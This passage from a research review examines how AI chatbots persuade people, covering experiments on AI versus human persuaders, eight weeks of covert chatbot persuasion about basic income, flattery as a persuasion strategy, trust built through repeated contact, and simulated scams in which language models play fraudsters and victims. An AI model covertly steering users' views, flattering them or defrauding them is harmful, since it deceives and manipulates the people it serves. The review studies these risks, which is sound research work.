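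It is also unclear why more claims help. Each may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one fact that convinces a particular person. A long list may also look impressive regardless of how good the argument is. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims (89% of the variation versus 75%), so people were not just responding to sound evidence.

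The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, although it made about 12 claims per conversation and they made fewer than five. The debaters' figure is implied by the reported effect of coaching, which raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%. This suggests that persuasion didn't depend only on the number of claims. The debaters may have chosen better claims or built better rapport, but the study can't show which.

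In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, which counts against such techniques. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and they may have turned to listening when facts weren't working. They were also strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may not keep its lead over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

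### Raising money and collecting signatures

The fourth experiment was the fundraising trial for Save the Children. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p.

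The roughly threefold advantage is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on donations.

The trial can't show which of the AI's advantages over the canvassers produced the donations. Argument is one candidate, because the researchers had told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. But participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. They rated it higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, and the largest gap was in helping them plan how to act, rather than in giving information.

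Hackenburg and colleagues' petition study gives a reason to doubt that information drives action. Among eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was one of the best at changing opinions but the worst at collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. In an earlier experiment in the same study, the versions of the AI that taught people most also changed opinions most (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not collect more signatures (a correlation of −0.15).

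This may be because the AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, who need a reason to sign now rather than more evidence. However, this does little to support the relationship view, because none of the eight strategies consisted of building rapport.

### What made models more persuasive

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with each other. They had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and varied the model's training and instructions.

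| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The first two gains come from post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model has learned to predict text. To get the second gain, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the participant's view. The 2.3 points apply to freely available models that the researchers adapted, and commercial models gained less.

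Personal information about the target adds only 0.4 points to the persuasiveness of an already persuasive AI, a surprisingly small gain if persuasion depends on knowing the target. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* seems to show a larger effect, since GPT-4 with personal data beat human opponents in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear winner. But that result compares GPT-4 with humans, so it doesn't show how much the personal data contributed.

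Comparing the instructions given to the models tests this more directly. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and invites people to talk about their own experiences, did significantly worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Of the eight instructions, it is the closest to building a relationship, although a nine-minute chat leaves little time to build one.

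Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between all the versions tested. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to persuade people, since telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A model may simply make more mistakes when it produces many claims quickly.

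### One message or a conversation

The same study found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on political topics in schools, in one of four ways:

- a general message
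- a message tailored to the participant
- a six-turn conversation with direct arguments
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which drew out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind and gave no new arguments

Most of these treatments moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The conversation with direct arguments did about as well as the general message. The interview was often the least effective and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. This is further evidence against the idea that attentive conversation without arguments persuades people.

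The results on conversation conflict less than they seem to. If conversation is 41% to 52% more persuasive than a message with an effect of 2.5 to 4 points, it adds only 1.0 to 2.1 points. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could easily have missed an advantage of that size.

The conversations also differed in how much material they added. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in all four conditions, and their participants spent a few minutes at most. In the *Science* study, the conversations supplied much more material than the message. If information accounts for most of the persuasion, a conversation should increase persuasion when it supplies more information, and otherwise make little difference.

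*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 arguing against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Compared with a chat about another topic, a full conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points and a single message by 10.3, about 79% as much (interval 58% to 101%). The single message also answered the participant's own reasons for believing the theory, so it had one of the main advantages of a conversation.

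### Removing the facts or the rapport

In another experiment, with 1,290 people, Costello and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of relationship and argument. They gave GPT-4 different instructions, then had another model rate how much GPT-4 relied on facts and how much on rapport, such as finding common ground and validating the participant's feelings.

| Instruction | Use of facts | Use of rapport | Fall in belief (points) |
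|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade the participant | normal | normal | 10.9 |
| Inform, don't persuade | about normal | much lower | 11.6 |
| Be as brief as possible | slightly lower | much lower | 13.8 |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | much lower | normal | 3.8 |

Removing the facts cut the persuasive effect by about two-thirds, although the AI built as much rapport as before. The effect did not detectably shrink when most of the rapport was removed. This is the best available evidence that argument matters more than friendliness, at least for changing beliefs within one conversation.

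However, the experiment could detect only large differences. The interval for the version that only informed people runs from 3.7 points worse than normal to 4.9 points better, so rapport might still account for up to a third of the effect. The version without facts also told more stories and appealed more to feelings, which may have irritated some people.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) varied an AI assistant's tone but kept its arguments the same. They asked 407 people whether an invented city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. The assistant then presented prepared arguments against the experts in either a neutral or a warm style.

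Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. Combining it with explanations based on the participant's job or hobbies brought persuasion back to about the level of the neutral version. Neither change detectably affected whether participants followed the assistant when deciding on the budget. But the warm style consisted of greetings, praise and emojis, which may seem insincere from a stranger. This differs from the warmth that develops over a week of messages about someone's job interview and their mother's illness.

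### How newer models compare

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. Conversations with AI raised support for this by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the gap could be due to the amount of persuasion, its quality, or both. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok 4 was generally the least.

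Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study, which was to use facts. On average it no longer helped. It lowered GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in an earlier experiment. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the instruction, but the gains were small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates.

The researchers then had a model rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten strategies. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive, while those that suggested concrete actions were much more persuasive. The second result may reflect reverse causation, because a chatbot may suggest writing to a politician only after the participant has begun to agree. Still, the findings show that telling a model to supply more facts doesn't always make it more persuasive.

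### The missing experiment

None of these studies built a relationship over several days and then varied the argument. An experiment that did so would randomly assign people to four groups, two of which would have a week of friendly conversation with an agent. On the last day, the agent would ask everyone to install the same harmless app, giving strong reasons to one of the two groups that had the conversations and one of the two that didn't, and weak reasons to the others.

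The groups without the friendly week should exchange the same number of messages with the agent as the other groups, but on neutral subjects. Otherwise the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of friendship from that of contact, which was a problem in the week-long texting study. They should also write the strong and weak reasons in advance, make them equally long and test them on other people. An agent that improvised might give better reasons to people it had got to know.

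The following percentages of people who install the app are invented, but they show what each view predicts:

| View | No rapport, weak reasons | No rapport, strong reasons | Rapport, weak reasons | Rapport, strong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relationship matters | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Only the argument matters | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Each adds something separately | 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
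| Rapport makes people listen to reasons | 20% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Rapport replaces reasons | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the last two rows, rapport changes the gap between strong and weak reasons in opposite directions. The gap grows from 10 points to 30 if rapport makes people listen, but shrinks from 20 points to zero if rapport replaces reasons. The second result would be more worrying for fraud, because a friendly agent could then succeed without a good argument. Comparing only a friendly agent with an unfriendly one doesn't distinguish these cases.

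The researchers would need about 170 people in each group, or nearly 700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change in the gap. Detecting a 10-point change would take about four times as many people. By comparison, 22 people finished the week-long texting study.

Researchers could also test several levels of rapport. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a way to adjust how strongly a model seeks a relationship. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions became more interested in AI companionship, and the effect was strongest at a moderate setting. An experiment with only one very affectionate agent might therefore underestimate the effect of rapport.

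The analysis should include everyone who started, even people who stopped replying before the request on the seventh day. Kindness may keep more people in the conversation until then, even if it does not make them more likely to agree. Counting only the people who reached the request would hide that effect.

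## Repeated contact: whether trust and influence grow

The idea that an agent builds trust through repeated contact combines three separate claims:

1. Trust rises with contact.
2. Influence rises with contact.
3. Influence rises because trust does.

Trust and influence can both grow without the trust causing the influence. You might come to trust Dana, the stranger from the online forum, but install the app only because repeated mentions of it made you curious. A warning about Dana's motives would then do little to protect you.

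### Whether trust rises with contact

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) followed 24 university students who talked to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten days. The agent had a memory and opened each session by referring to an earlier one. After every session, the students rated it from 1 to 7 on familiarity, memory, the quality of the conversation, enjoyment, and how comfortable they felt talking about personal matters.

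Of the five ratings, only comfort with personal matters rose reliably, by 0.08 points per session, or about 0.7 points from the first session to the last. Familiarity barely changed, at 0.005 points per session. None of the ratings measures trust directly, but comfort comes closest, because people who disclose personal matters make themselves vulnerable. With only 24 students, the study could have missed slow growth in the other ratings.

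The students' ratings sometimes jumped or dropped sharply between sessions. Sumida and colleagues call a change a "surge" if it is more than one standard deviation above the average change, and a "crash" if it is more than one below. Depending on the rating, 14% to 23% of changes were surges and 9% to 17% were crashes. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 16% would fall in each group, so ordinary daily variation could produce most of the surges and crashes. Enjoyment ratings are a partial exception because they had more very large drops than a bell curve would produce.

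The interviews are better evidence that a single event can change a relationship. One student said that after the agent forgot their cat's name and repeated its earlier questions, they used it for speaking practice instead of trying to build a relationship. In the equations behind PhySE, the system for attackers with smart glasses, trust recovers quickly after a slip, but this student's trust did not. One case can't show how common that is.

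In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), people who already used a companion chatbot, such as Replika, chatted once a week with a plain chatbot built by the researchers. At first they saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their ratings of the two became more similar. This suggests people can start to form a relationship with a new chatbot in a few short conversations. But the study had no comparison group, and only 84 of the 110 participants remained in the fourth week. If those who disliked the new chatbot were more likely to leave, the ratings would have converged even if nobody changed their mind.

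A randomised trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found less change. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

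The averages may hide differences between people. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. People who wanted company at the start were more likely to see it as humanlike. These are correlations, and trust in the chatbot was not among the main outcomes, but they suggest that a persuader who relies on a growing bond would succeed much more with some targets than with others.

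### Five conversations with a right or wrong assistant

To test whether influence grows, researchers need to measure it more than once or vary what happened earlier. Jones and colleagues did both in their experiments on advice about reasoning questions. The first four discussions gave the assistant a track record. A "helpful" assistant argued for the correct answer every time, a "mixed" one half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never. In the fifth discussion, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded them.

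The researchers also varied feedback by showing only some participants the correct answer after each discussion, so the rest never learned whether the assistant had been right.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
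| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4 | 140 online adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

When people received feedback, they followed an assistant with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the unhelpful assistant even did better than the helpful one (48% against 38%), but a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

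The percentages are lower in the third experiment because, unlike before, participants had felt sure about the last question. They had already answered it correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The 48% is the share of these students who gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of, on the advice of an assistant that had been wrong four times.

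In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with a participant in one of the first four discussions, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was helpful and 53% if it was unhelpful. So people resisted some of the false arguments, even without feedback. But they didn't become more sceptical of the assistant, and followed it just as often in the last discussion, perhaps because they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

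Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their evidence for the loss is strong, but their evidence against a gain is weaker because trust had little room to rise. In the fourth experiment, designed to make early and late discussions comparable, the AI won 83% of the first discussions in which it disagreed with the participant. After a helpful record, it won 90% of the last such discussions, but the increase was not statistically significant.

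That comparison also made a gain harder to detect. The AI was arguing for the truth in about 80% of the first discussions but only half of the last ones, and true answers are generally easier to defend. When Jones and colleagues used a set of first discussions in which the AI was right half the time, its success rose from 74% in those discussions to 90% in the last ones (p = 0.041). Another analysis, which kept all the first discussions and adjusted for truth, gave weaker evidence of a gain (p = 0.098). A good record may therefore increase an AI's influence somewhat, as long as people know the record is good.

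The fourth experiment also included 123 participants whose advisor was another person. Over all five discussions, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. In first discussions that began with a disagreement, before either advisor had a record, participants already ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. A good record hardly helped the human advisors. Participants ended up with their answer in 51% of the last discussions after a helpful record and 45% after a mixed one.

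Part of the reason may be that human advisors often explained correct answers badly. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One human advisor told a participant that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Even if feedback confirmed the answer, the explanation was unlikely to improve the advisor's reputation.

These experiments are good evidence about feedback, but they involve very little contact. In the first one, discussions averaged 1.2 minutes, so participants spent about six minutes with the assistant. The students in the first three experiments came from one American university and were about 21 on average, while the online adults in the fourth were about 37. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and people might check an assistant's advice more carefully if a mistake cost them money. They might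 also become more attached to the assistant over months of use.

### Whether trust explains the influence

The third experiment also tested whether influence depends on a relationship. About half of the students saw only bare hints, which could establish a record of accuracy without any friendliness. When students received feedback, they followed hints 25% of the time after four correct ones and 6% of the time after four wrong ones.

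A good record multiplied the odds of success by about five for hints and by between seven and eight for conversations, and the difference between these increases was not significant. People may therefore have learned that the assistant's answers were usually right, as they would learn to rely on an accurate thermometer. Conversation may still add to the effect of a good record, which raised success by 46 percentage points in conversation and only 19 for hints. Conversation's larger gain was also just significant when the researchers measured changes in confidence instead (p = 0.049).

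Participants' opinions of the assistant did not always match their behavior. In the first experiment, they rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful assistant's advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed its advice in the last discussion. Some may have lowered their rating after learning the last answer, but distrust did not build fast enough to stop most participants from taking the advice.

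The same participants were also unsure why the assistant had been wrong so often. On average, they rated an honest mistake and an instruction to mislead them about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although only the second was true. This matters for trust in the sense of expecting good conduct, because people may forgive an advisor they think is incompetent but would drop it if they knew it was working against them.

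Flattery is the strategy most closely associated with success in these experiments. Jones and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in all 3,563 conversations. After adjustment for other strategies, the AI's odds of success were about 1.8 times as high when it flattered the participant. That would mean a rise from a 50% chance of persuasion to about 65%.

But the AI may have flattered people who were already changing their minds. The researchers therefore looked only at the AI's opening message and adjusted for what the participant had written first, and flattery still predicted success. Participants may still have differed in ways their messages didn't reveal. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions. In the randomised experiment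 about an invented city's flood barrier, a warm style that included praise made the assistant less persuasive. Flattery may help with some people, but the evidence doesn't show that it causes much of the influence.

Randomly varying how credible the persuader seems is a better test of cause and effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger warning added a photo of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

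Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The stronger warning cut that reduction by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), to 0.86 points, and lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. Damaging a chatbot's credibility therefore reduces its influence.

This supports the third claim only in part. The experiment lowered credibility, and raising it might not have an equally large effect, especially if most people already trust chatbots on factual questions. Almost three-quarters of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning. People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they may have been defending their party as well as trusting ChatGPT less. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the warning had a different effect on people who trusted AI more.

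### Eight weeks of arguments in passing

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied contact on a much longer scale. They built a chatbot platform similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

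- 1,422 people used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, in a sentence or two, whenever the topic fitted the conversation
- 1,106 people used the ordinary version
- 632 people used the ordinary version and, in the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). This effect is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test in advance. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations.

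Influence did not visibly grow with repeated contact. Participants answered one of the questions on basic income in seven weekly surveys, and the estimated effect of the covert arguments stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations. None of these estimates was statistically significant.

The paper describes the open conversation as about ten times as effective as the covert arguments, but it also gives their effects as 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The numbers differ because they come from different measures:

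| Measure | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions combined (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 | about 10 |
| The same questions (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 | about 10 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no (percentage points) | 1 | 21 | about 21 |

The last row uses only one question and counts only people who switched between supporting the payment and not supporting it. Someone who moved from "strongly oppose" to neutral would count as unchanged, though the other two measures would record the move. The estimate of 1 point is also very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. At the upper end, the open conversation would be only about six times as effective. The combined measure is more reliable, but "ten times" is still approximate. If the true covert effect were 0.07 standard deviations, the ratio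 would be about five.

Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the weeks before the covert arguments began. This fits the claim that trust grows with repeated contact, although the rise is small and there was no comparison group. Familiarity doesn't seem to have given the platform much extra influence. The views of people who already trusted it moved slightly more than those of others (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

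People with no history on the platform were also easy to persuade openly. In a test before the launch, a single conversation about basic income shifted their views by 0.56 standard deviations with one of the platform's two models and 0.82 with the other. These results show that a chatbot can be very persuasive without weeks of prior contact, but they can't show that familiarity makes people harder to persuade, because the participants in that test came from a different source.

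### Dose, topic and covertness

The simplest explanation for the weak covert effect is that people received few arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. On average, participants had 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

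The topic rarely came up, but that explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only those who received them, the effect on these people was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

Each argument was therefore weaker too, perhaps because two passing sentences can't answer objections or supply much evidence. Timing probably mattered as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations. This comparison is not randomised, but it suggests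 that some of the difference arose because the covert effect faded over time.

More arguments did not lead to more persuasion. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often basic income would come up naturally. The third of people with the highest predictions went on to have 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the lowest, but the effect was no larger in the high-prediction group. Because the two groups differed by only about one brief conversation, this is weak evidence about the effect of many more conversations.

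Resistance to the topic probably does not explain this, because the open conversation changed many people's views on basic income. The researchers chose the topic because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. Immigration and abortion would have given the chatbot fewer opportunities, since they came up in only 0.3% and 0.04% of conversations on the platform, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

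Covertness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. Before the main experiment, the researchers had tested a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, so everyone had a reason to engage with the topic. Participants shifted toward that view by 0.17 standard deviations compared with people whose chatbot gave a balanced account, about five times the effect on basic income. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. The topics and comparison groups differ, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of a full conversation, but the earlier one showed that people can be persuaded without knowing that a chatbot has been told to persuade them.

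Staying covert limits how often a chatbot can raise a subject. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say the platform was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, though they didn't send significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people per conversation but lose users.

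### Getting people to listen

Unlike most persuasion studies, the eight-week experiment separates the ability to change a listener's mind from the ability to get people to listen. For example, a persuader who convinces 20% of listeners but reaches only 5% of the public would convince 1% of the public. Another who convinces 5% of listeners but reaches half the public would convince 2.5%, despite being only a quarter as persuasive in conversation.

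*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with Claude models were about as persuasive as political videos, in two experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. In the first experiment, support for helping undocumented immigrants pay for college and giving them other benefits rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale after a conversation and 0.35 after a three-minute video. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained.

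Chen and colleagues then added the cost of getting people's attention. For example, if it costs $5 to get one person through a conversation, and one in ten changes their mind, each persuaded person costs $50. Using figures from real campaigns, they estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But they considered traditional methods much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy millions of advertising slots but can't easily find millions of people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot.

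In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, newer models outperformed a campaign video, which should lower the cost per persuaded voter. But a more persuasive model doesn't necessarily reach more people. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

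Most studies of repeated contact pay participants to keep them from dropping out. Guingrich and Graziano offered up to $10 extra a week for daily use, and their participants completed the task on 6.6 days out of seven. Velez and colleagues paid $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. Hwang and colleagues paid $6.50 for each session and still lost almost a quarter of their participants in four weeks. Without payment, many more people would probably stop replying.

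Repeated contact could also help a persuader because opinions drift back after a conversation. If half of an effect disappears within five weeks, a second conversation might restore the lost half, even if it is no more persuasive than the first. None of these experiments tested whether it does.

If most people ignore a persuasive agent, the protection this gives depends on the persuader's goal. A political campaign has to reach a large share of voters, so such an agent is of little use to it. A fraudster can profit from a tiny share. If an agent writes to 10,000 strangers and only 1% are still replying after a week, it has 100 people to ask for money, all of whom have chosen to keep talking.

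## Simulated targets: what models playing victims can and cannot show

Simulated targets, usually language models that play the person being persuaded, let researchers test frauds cheaply and without harming anyone. Researchers can also replay a conversation. Suppose Dana, the agent from the online forum, spends a week befriending a simulated target and then asks it to install an app. The researchers can restore the conversation to the moment before the request and try a different one on the same target. They can't do this with a person, who would remember the first request.

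These advantages only help if the target responds roughly as people do. Otherwise, even a large and perfectly repeatable experiment will give precise results only about the language model.

### From instructions to a result

Most simulations go through four steps:

1. Assign roles. One model receives a goal, such as obtaining a payment, and the other receives a part to play, such as an online shopper.
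2. Run the dialogue. The models take turns until the persuader succeeds, the target recognises the scam, or the conversation reaches a maximum length.
3. Judge the outcome. A fixed rule or a language model decides which of these happened.
4. Audit the judge. People read the transcripts and correct mistakes.

Auditing the judge model's labels matters because it may count a polite reply as consent. Suppose it counts 100 successful frauds in 1,000 dialogues, but in 40 of those 100 the target only wrote that the offer sounded interesting. Removing those 40 lowers the success rate from 10% to 6%. But even a perfect audit only establishes what happened in the transcript, and a person might have replied differently from the model playing the victim.

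### 18,648 simulated scams

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 8,960 dialogues in Chinese and 9,688 in English. They ran about 1,865 dialogues for each of ten types of fraud, including fake investments, fake loans, online romance, false police officers and criminals posing as an acquaintance. The scenarios came from case descriptions published by China's Ministry of Public Security.

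Each of eight models played both fraudster and victim against every model, including itself. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models because these refused to play a fraudster from the first message. The victim's instructions described an ordinary person and suggested no defence. Conversations lasted at most ten turns. The fraudster model labelled the outcome at the end, and two people checked every dialogue and corrected any wrong labels.

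| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The victim complied | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The victim recognised the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No clear result | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| Error, usually a safety refusal | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Yuan and colleagues warn readers not to treat the success rates as estimates of how often real scams work. Their own results by model show why. These are the success rates in English for five of the eight:

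| Model | Success as fraudster | Fraudsters' success against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.4% | 16.5% |

The same set of fraudsters succeeded about twenty times as often against Qwen-Max as against DeepSeek-R1. Either model could play the "ordinary person" in a simulation, and the study gives no indication of which behaves more like one. In Chinese, the easiest model to defraud was Llama instead of Qwen-Max.

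Refusals also distort the comparison of skill between languages. Grok 4 succeeded as a fraudster in 3.8% of its Chinese dialogues and 8.5% of its English ones, but 51% of the Chinese dialogues ended in an error, compared with 12% of the English ones. Among dialogues without errors, the success rates were about 7.7% in Chinese and 9.7% in English.

The study is more informative about how victims resisted. The researchers used software to group the victims' messages by topic, then linked the topics to ten types of defence. These are some of them, with the share of dialogues linked to each:

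| Defence | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a move to a private channel | 95% | 71% |
| Doubting the other party's credentials | 78% | 74% |
| Checking identity through an official channel | 48% | 53% |
| Delaying the decision | 38% | 54% |
| Being ready to end the conversation at any point | 0% | 2% |

The percentages are rough because each dialogue received a single topic, which could count towards several defences. Still, the last row reflects a difference from real life. People can protect themselves from a fraudster by not replying, but the simulated victims had to answer until the dialogue met one of the stopping conditions. A simulation like this can't measure how many people a fraudster would lose because they didn't reply.

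The study by Yuan and colleagues also provides little evidence about trust that builds slowly. Only 17% of the Chinese dialogues and 20% of the English ones were linked to rapport-building by the fraudster, while more than 80% were linked to attempts to move the victim to another channel. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that month-long conversations might involve other strategies.

### Giving the victim a personality

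A single "ordinary person" can't represent everyone a fraudster might contact. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives its simulated victims different personalities, using the Big Five traits that are standard in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions).

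The researchers generated 1,350 conversations in the style of LinkedIn messages. In 900 of them, the attacker posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tried to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property. The other 450 were harmless conversations for comparison.

Two people and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each attack as unsuccessful, partially successful or highly successful. An attack could count as partially successful if the victim seemed to trust the attacker by the end, even without revealing anything. The three raters agreed well, with a kappa of 0.796, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

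Highly successful attacks were more common against victims with high agreeableness or high conscientiousness. The agreeableness result matches earlier research, but this is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the model may only have learned a stereotype. Language models learn from text in which agreeable people are trusting, so a model told to play an agreeable person will probably write trusting replies.

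In their review of earlier work, Kumarage and colleagues cite low conscientiousness as a risk, because careless people are less guarded online. In their simulation, high conscientiousness was the risk instead, and they explained that conscientious people follow rules and may obey an attacker who seems official. Both explanations are plausible, and real people may well differ from one situation to another. But if the researchers can explain either result, neither result confirms that the simulated victims behave like people. A model playing a conscientious person might also answer a recruiter's questions thoroughly because thoroughness is part of the description it was given.

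The simulation may be more useful for testing software that detects fraud. A language model given two labelled examples correctly classified 66.8% of the test conversations as attacks or harmless, and a new detector by Kumarage and colleagues reached 81.3%. Existing detectors found partially successful attacks particularly hard to recognise, because the attacker built trust without openly asking for secrets. However, the new detector received the victim's personality traits in advance, which a real service would first have to work out.

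### Trust between models

The scam simulations mixed friendliness with arguments. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) separated them by keeping the arguments identical. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, always pairing a model with a copy of itself.

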